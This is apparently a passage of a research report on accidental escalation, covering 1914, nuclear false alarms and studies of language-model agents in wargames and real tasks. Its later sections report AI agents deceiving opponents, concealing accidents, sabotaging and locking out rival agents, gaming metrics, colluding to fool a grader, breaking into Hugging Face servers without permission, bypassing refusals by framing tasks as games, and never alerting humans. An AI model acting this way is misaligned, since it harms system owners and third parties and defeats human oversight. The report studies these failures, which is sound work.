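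Governments' behaviour in the last days before the war also counts against the idea that they panicked over who would strike first. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, they gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike in order to look like the defender. The French president kept troops ten kilometres back from the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. German leaders could present the war as self-defence because Russia had mobilised first. A government that feared losing everything to a first strike would probably not have delayed for the sake of appearances.

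Even so, a leader can accept the risk of a war without choosing the war. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, used a close assistant's diary to examine the policy of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann Hollweg backed a local war against Serbia as a "calculated risk". It might split Germany's opponents, or it might bring a war with Russia and France, which he was prepared to accept. According to a reply to Trachtenberg in a forum run by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians and security scholars, moving toward war and looking for a settlement were never separate. The danger of war put pressure on governments to compromise, so a leader who wanted a compromise had a reason to let the danger grow.

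Jervis doubts that the misreadings of July 1914 were decisive. He thinks Germany would probably have fought even if it had known it would face Russia, France and Britain together. But all of the governments expected a short war, and Jervis argues that they would have preferred concessions if they had foreseen four years of slaughter.

Trachtenberg, Blainey and Howard have the stronger argument about accidental war. People with authority made every important decision in 1914, and several of them knew that it could mean a general war. But the war they got was far worse than the one they had risked. The events of 1914 are better evidence that deliberate steps can add up to an outcome nobody wanted than that military machinery can run by itself.

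### False alarms and near misses

The mobilisation plans of 1914 needed days to take effect. By the 1960s a missile could cross the Arctic in half an hour, and the two nuclear powers had built warning networks that had to work faster than that. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who is interested in such networks, sorts systems by whether their parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee, and by whether they are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can isolate it.

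Military early warning systems, like nuclear power plants, are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is also tightly coupled, but it is simple, so everyone can understand what happened when it fails, as Perrow explains in *Normal Accidents*. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its muddles rarely do much harm. Perrow calls accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra precautions don't always help, since they add complexity. Perrow notes that the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

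Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe this theory and its main rival, the study of high reliability organisations. Scholars in the rival school hold that backups, constant training and a strong safety culture can keep even dangerous systems very safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on formerly classified records of US nuclear forces. He largely sided with Perrow because of the "close calls" in those records.

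Several false alarms date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the night of 25 October a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, but the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

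In the best-known incident of that crisis, on 27 October, US warships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of the men involved, its captain thought war might have started and wanted to prepare the torpedo, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Their accounts, given decades later, disagree on how close the captain came to firing.

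On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

Soviet systems had similar problems. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite network reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft on higher alert. A US intelligence review board warned in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger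 without realising it. The historian Simon Miles argues from Eastern bloc records in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the scare was much smaller than the board suggested.

Optimists see layers of protection in these stories. A false alarm would have had to convince several people in turn, none of whom wanted a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had their own reasons for doubt when ground radars detected no missiles. Sagan is less reassured, because he thinks the good sense of whoever was on duty, such as the man in the car at Volk Field, often stopped the trouble, rather than the design of the system.

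The records can't settle this because they don't show what a different officer would have done, or what a president would have ordered if the 1979 alarm had lasted another ten minutes. Some of the most important Soviet files remain closed, and armed forces on both sides had reasons to play down their mistakes.

There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 3% a year it would still be about 10%. So the historical record makes a very high risk implausible, but we can't use it to tell a risk of 1% a year from one in a million. The record may also make the risk look lower than it was, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to do the calculation.

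### The argument for a "flash war"

In 1979 and 1983 people had a few minutes to doubt the warnings from their machines. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons could remove those minutes. He calls the result a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* makes the same argument about military systems that recommend or choose actions. It overstates the role of fast trading programs in the crash, but the comparison requires only that their reactions to one another made the crash worse.

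The argument begins with the speed of military AI, which can take in information and change tactics in fractions of a second. Two such systems could go through many rounds before a person understood the first one. But speed alone does not make a conflict grow. When the loop gain is below 1, each round is weaker than the last, and faster agents only make the exchange die down sooner. Most weapons also take time to travel. In one of the center's examples, an AI system detects Russian tanks crossing into the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, which takes the tanks hours. Cyber operations come much closer to the speed of financial trading.

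Opacity is supposed to make escalation more likely, because each side cannot see inside the other's software and may mistake a malfunction for an attack. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, illustrates this with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Iran's leaders believed the attack was deliberate. The example has two weaknesses. The essay attributes the mistake to the ship's automated system, but the US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Iran's belief also did not widen the war. Two weeks after the airliner was shot down, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think fear of direct American intervention was one reason.

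Human intentions are opaque too. Jervis notes that governments often can't establish one another's intentions even with the archives open. Software might make an apology easier to believe, since a government can blame a fault without admitting that it gave an order. But a government can also blame a fault for something it did deliberately, and opponents know that.

The premise about untested interaction is the hardest to answer. Rivals do not let each other try out their weapons in advance, so two opposing systems may get their first full test in a real crisis. Even allies have had trouble with this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Nobody retaliated, because they were on the same side. Automated defences have guarded ships and bases for decades without starting a war, but most of them only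 shoot at incoming objects. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen between two systems that are both allowed to hit back at the attacker.

Finally, people have less time to use their judgement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects that commanders with only minutes to respond would approve whatever the AI recommended, so a person would still sign off on each decision without really making it. The Forge adds that people who supervise reliable machines stop paying close attention and miss rare errors. Petrov is a counterexample, but he was watching a new system that he had reasons to distrust, and he would have found a better one harder to doubt.

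Human judgement does not always restrain escalation, however. Leaders in 1914 had weeks to think and still went to war. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data under stress, and the center itself warns that people who step in can add to the confusion.

Research on drones gives another reason to question the argument. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys to compare how military officers respond to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft. According to The Forge's summary of the results, officers retaliated less aggressively for a drone. A 2019 incident fits this finding. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered an attack on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United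 States instead used cyber attacks against Iranian radar and missile sites.

The essay in The Forge draws the opposite lesson from the same incident, that Iran may have been more willing to shoot in the first place because no pilot was at risk. The essay makes a similar argument about February 2018, when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel hit Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm things down. Iran would probably not have sent a piloted aircraft. But the second round of Israeli strikes came after Israel lost a crewed plane, as one would expect from Lin-Greenberg's results.

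Drones may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. If they doubled the number of incidents, the chance of escalation in each would have to fall by more than half for the total risk to go down. Lin-Greenberg compared responses to a loss, but did not measure how many more losses there would be. In contrast to the drone research, a wargame that RAND published in 2020, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It was a single game with human players, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

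More fundamentally, the drone incidents are a poor test of a flash war because people flew the aircraft or gave them their missions, and people decided how to retaliate. Trump could call off the attack on Iran because no program had the authority to launch it.

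## What happens when language models face each other in simulated crises?

In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of one model in charge of eight countries and let them choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI's brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. Jensen,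 Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

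Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions were ranked from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities, but the models saw only a description of each action and not its rank. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

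The models deceived their opponents by signaling one action and taking another. At lower levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels, it escalated further than it had signaled in 60% to 70% of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and 95% of games reached or passed the rung of limited nuclear use. The 95% figure, which attracted headlines, is less alarming than it sounds because two of the rungs above limited use are threats against cities, not strikes, so a threat alone counts. Long games also give players many chances to make a rare choice. If each choice had a 10% chance of reaching that level, an average game, in which the two players make roughly 31 choices between them, would reach it with probability 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%.

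Threats seldom made the other side back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level acts, most of which were signals and threats. For acts at or above limited nuclear use, Payne gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% in another, the latter based on 28 cases. Showing that threats made matters worse would require comparing these rates with how often opponents de-escalated after milder acts.

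No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules explain much of it. A model that conceded more than its opponent lost territory, and peace earned no reward. One scenario also included a warning that backing down would make allies defect.

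The outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. In that scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. These are single games, but they illustrate why testing one agent's reaction rule is of little use for predicting what a pair will do.

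### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidental escalation into the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The program afterwards told the model that this had been an accident, but showed its opponent only the action.

Here too, a small chance of an accident on each act adds up over a game. The average game had about 13 nuclear-level acts, each with a 10% chance of an accident, so the chance of at least one accident was about 75% (1 − 0.9¹³). Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%), 46 times in all.

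Although the instructions had prompted the models to consider revealing their accidents, none ever told its opponent that an act had been unintended. Some instead tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and it planned to use that impression to secure its gains.

The opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. For Claude's opponents, though, it was often a sensible guess. On the higher rungs, Claude usually escalated further than it had signaled, and accidents affected far fewer acts, so any particular overshoot was probably deliberate, and an agent that regularly exceeds its signals will have trouble persuading others that a real accident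 was unintended.

Three sides launched an all-out nuclear attack, but only one, Gemini, chose to. Its instructions for that game included a warning that the enemy was about to strike. The other two attacks were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and, in the other, nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program raised the first choice by one rung and the second by three, which turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population.

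The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this design. The accidents only made actions more aggressive, whereas a real fault can also make an attack fail. The two accidents that led to all-out war ended the game at once, so GPT-5.2 could not explain itself. Payne's totals also include actions that the program had escalated. An increase of three rungs is enough to turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike, so some of the nuclear use in the results may not have been any model's choice.

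Only three games had no accidents, so the tournament can't show how much the accidents added to later escalation. The evidence that the models stayed silent about accidents is stronger, because they had up to 44 chances to explain one and never did. But the game rewarded intimidation, so staying silent may have been a good strategy.

### Deadlines and known endings

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline. Its most escalatory action in a typical open-ended game was deploying nuclear weapons near the front, while in a typical game with a deadline it was threatening cities. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it would lose everything unless it gained ground immediately. It then used a nuclear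 weapon and won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games, but only two of six with a deadline.

Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

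In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. In each round, the agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting, but gave them no numerical values. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played four versions of the game 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

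| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Chupilkin calls this game a security dilemma, but an agent here can attack for gain and not only out of fear, unlike in Schelling's game of surprise attack. Nearly all the wars began before either side had done anything for the other to react to, so they weren't spirals of mutual reaction.

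Every version ended after at most ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one. Knowing it was enough to produce war in all 80 games, including those of Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version. Many agents reasoned backwards from the last round, as in the standard argument that cooperation breaks down when the end is known. Gemini named the method "backward induction". The models may have recognised a textbook exercise, and real conflicts rarely have a final round that everyone knows in advance, though agents with fixed-term tasks might face one.

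Adding a third agent raised the war rate for all four models, partly because there was one more agent that might attack. GPT-5 Mini avoided war in 25% of its two-agent games. If its copies decided independently, each held back half the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Three copies would then all hold back 12.5% of the time, for a war rate of 87.5%. The actual rate was 95%. Claude Sonnet's rise from zero to 30% is harder to explain this way. Adding a third agent seems to have made it more willing to attack.

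Wars were less common when agents could send messages, but the whole drop came in the first round, before they could read each other's messages. There were 33 first-round attacks in 80 games, compared with 51 in the basic version. Just knowing that the other side would read their messages seems to have changed some agents' choices. In games that got past the first round, agents used messages to build trust. One copy of GPT-5 proposed a rule that either side should announce an attack one round in advance.

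### Answers that change with the question

Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI tested how stable such choices are. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

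The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. But Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

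The low rate of nuclear use more likely reflects the benchmark's format than a less aggressive set of models, because GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's tournament. In the benchmark, models make one decision at a time, with no opponent to respond and no territory to win.

The models' choices also depended heavily on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference need not be a bias, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

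The language of the prompt can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a contest where only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and nobody could retaliate. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese when its side was ahead. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

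The language in which the model reasoned affected its decisions more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet's launch rate was 93% when it was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs that the prompt never mentioned. The instruction to reason in English also had an effect, raising the launch rate from 40% to 93%. A developer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to change any decision.

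Some newer models are just as sensitive to details. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same generation, did not show this pattern. The test involved a single decision, so it doesn't show how these models would treat each other over many rounds.

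### How much of this applies to real agents

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about the models and not about human crises. This is a strong objection to using such games to forecast wars, but a weak one here, because this report is about the models. The games' relevance here depends on whether a model playing a president behaves like an agent doing a job.

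There are good reasons to doubt it. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures, so some of the recklessness came from the instructions. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Similarly, models that would not pick out targets in drone and satellite images did so once they thought it was a game, according to Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). A model may therefore be more aggressive in a simulation than in a task it believes to be real. An operator can also get around a refusal by calling the real task a game.

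The prompts also pushed the models to win. Touchent did not mention civilians and told the models that their leaders expected victory. Human leaders have much to lose besides the conflict itself, and a company's agent usually has instructions about cost, law and customers that these games lack.

Nobody knows how much of the aggression comes from the models themselves. Panda and Reddie suspect it comes from the training texts, because writers on nuclear strategy have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. If they are right, an agent that negotiates deliveries might have learned quite different habits. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear states led by AI and concluded that the source is still unknown. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the model that decides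 what happens after each move can also contribute to escalation. Rivera and colleagues used a separate model to describe the consequences of each day's actions, so their results depend on that model as well as on the players.

Given these objections, neither the exact rates of war and nuclear use nor the "personalities" that Payne describes are reliable. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 was a "calculating hawk" and GPT-5.2 was passive unless it faced a deadline. In Chupilkin's game, Claude Sonnet was by far the most peaceful model and GPT-5 the most warlike. The two studies used different model versions and different rules, and a label that reverses when the rules change is of little use for predicting how an agent will behave in a new setting.

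The best-supported finding is that the models' choices are unstable. Separate researchers found this using different methods, and the evidence includes hundreds of thousands of answers. This instability makes the reaction rules in the earlier sections harder to apply, because a language model can respond to the same act in a range of ways, each with its own probability, and a changed instruction can shift all of those probabilities. A developer who tests an agent only once may see a mild response and miss the harsher ones it could also give.

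The evidence that a known ending affects agents' behavior is also fairly strong. Chupilkin changed only what the agents knew about the length of the game, all four models responded in the same direction, and game theory predicts the result. The size of the effect in less artificial settings is still unknown.

The finding that models stay silent about accidents has weaker support, since it comes from one tournament whose rules gave players little reason to be honest. A fairer test would reward both sides for avoiding war and let accidents weaken an action as well as strengthen it.

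## What have working AI agents done when they got in one another's way?

AI agents have also sabotaged one another during ordinary programming work, with no invented crisis and no reward for intimidation. The clearest evidence is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, after its staff noticed similar behaviour in real use.

### A fight over one program

In each run, Anthropic started three copies of one Claude model on separate computers and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program was on a fourth computer that all three could change. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

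All of the models soon noticed interference with their work and assumed it was deliberate. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's work, and planted code that looked as if another agent had written it. These attacks became more aggressive over time.

Some runs ended when one agent cut off the others' access, and others when all but one agent gave up. Some ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

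Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes this to the models' failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because a run could count as a truce even if it began with a lockout. Both Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating. They were also more capable, so they could take forceful steps sooner. In one run, Mythos Preview described a lockout as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. On a company's live system, a lockout could do damage well before the agent apologised for it.

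The agents' suspicion fits the spiral model, since each mistook the side effects of another's instructions for hostility. But their aims also conflicted, because the program could not end up in three languages at once. Talking could correct the agents' mistake about one another's motives, but they still could not all succeed.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest over whose version performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. If three real customers had given those instructions, two of them would have lost out under a deal they never approved.

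These agents count as independently deployed because Anthropic gave them separate tasks and no plan for dealing with one another. However, they were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to infer one another's goals. Agents from rival companies might reach a truce less often.

### Why similar agents fail together

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted without so many requests, so the size of the loss is unclear.

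This could happen without any agent being hostile. An agent that asks more often is more likely to get the next free place, as long as the others don't do the same. When they all ask more often, none gains an advantage, and they overload the system they depend on.

The agents' similarity made this worse. People in the same position would probably have tried a wider range of approaches, but copies of one model differ only in the information they have worked with and the software around them. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Copies playing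 rival shops matched one another's prices to the penny.

Correlated choices can turn a tolerable error rate into a serious risk. Suppose ten agents share a system that can withstand floods of requests from up to three of them, and each agent has a 10% chance of deciding to flood it. If they decide independently, four or more will do so about 1.3% of the time. If they always decide alike, all ten will flood the system 10% of the time. In both cases an average of one agent floods the system, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

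Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. But they may still use the same websites and code. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that a single feature of a widely used website or codebase could make many agents misbehave at once, even if they never communicate.

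### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were also very similar to one another. METR attributes about 95% of them to one unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret text as proof.

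The test's creators unintentionally included many impossible tasks. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

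On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the secret text without doing the task, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the grader, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the grader worked.

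Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files there. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The attack was pointless even by the agents' own standards, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how they had obtained the text. They could have submitted it days earlier and received full marks.

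METR had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
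| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff had no time to check this sorting in detail, but it suggests that most of the agents joined because they thought joining would help with their own tasks.

Still, some agents helped the group at their own expense by running experiments that could end their own chances of passing but would give the others information. Agents with plenty of time left recruited others that were close to their limits, and sometimes pressed those that hesitated. One agent that had promised to take part in such an experiment tried to delay it by two hours, until another told it that the result would save hundreds.

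Most agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to join. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

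OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised communication happened because they carried this habit over into tasks they were supposed to do alone. The company's technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, describes the main model as trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. METR did not examine the training, so this explanation rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

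It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 that found it were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, and probably not typical. They also learned of the same opportunity at about the same time, and because they were copies, they might have acted alike without influencing one another. The "GO" message shows that one agent could overcome another's doubts, but we can't tell from the 90% participation rate how often this happened.

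The agents got in one another's way even while they cooperated. They introduced rules such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to protect shared work, with mixed success. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, took their silence as consent, and went ahead. Another complained that a rival group's programs were blocking its own and that the group had ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

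The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of this material. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, agents running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary products would behave this way. Anderson describes similar behavior by another developer's model. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were supposed to be separate.

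The attack is weaker evidence of how agents from competing companies would behave. OpenAI's agents were independently deployed, but they had one owner, nearly identical models and a common interest in fooling the same grader. Rival companies' agents would have fewer reasons to trust or help one another.

### Agents with different owners

In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested agents in a setting closer to everyday use. The study used six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer, and access to email and a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

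One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for about an hour, designed a set of rules for coordinating agents, and then stopped on their own. Flux also set up a program to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In another exchange, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began to publish its source code to compare the two. Ash recognised the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to realise its error.

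If two agents are each instructed to answer every message, the loop gain is 1, because each message produces one reply. As in the arms race, adding a third agent would make this unstable, because each message would then produce two replies. A single message would lead to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show what can happen but not how often it does. Humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents could act on their own schedule, but they rarely did and usually asked for instructions instead. So although the agents ran on separate computers and used a mix of models, the study contains little independent interaction between them.

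Wikipedia has a much longer record of interactions between programs with different owners. Volunteers write bots that correct links, remove vandalism and make other routine edits. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often these bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, compared with 3 times for humans reverting other humans. However, bots edit far more than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts.

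The typical gap between one bot's revert and the next was about a month, partly because bots work through articles systematically and Wikipedia limits how often they can edit. Some exchanges lasted for years. Most involved bots that maintained links between language editions with slightly different naming rules. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) likewise explains that bots with different instructions can keep reverting each other indefinitely because they follow their programming. Each revert prompts one in return, so the loop gain is 1, as in the tit-for-tat feud.

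Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and looked at why the bots had made these edits. They found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance, and often collaboration. In one example from March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in about 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between its language editions to a central database, and Addbot was removing the old links with the approval of the affected communities. This happened outside the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as a huge conflict.

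Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case because they checked what the reverts were for. They accept that real bot fights happen, but a revert alone shows only that one bot undid another's work. Wikipedia's bots come closest to independent deployment in that different people wrote and ran them for their own purposes. But on English Wikipedia, a committee had to approve each bot's task before it could edit articles, its owner had to answer complaints, and any administrator could block a bot that malfunctioned.

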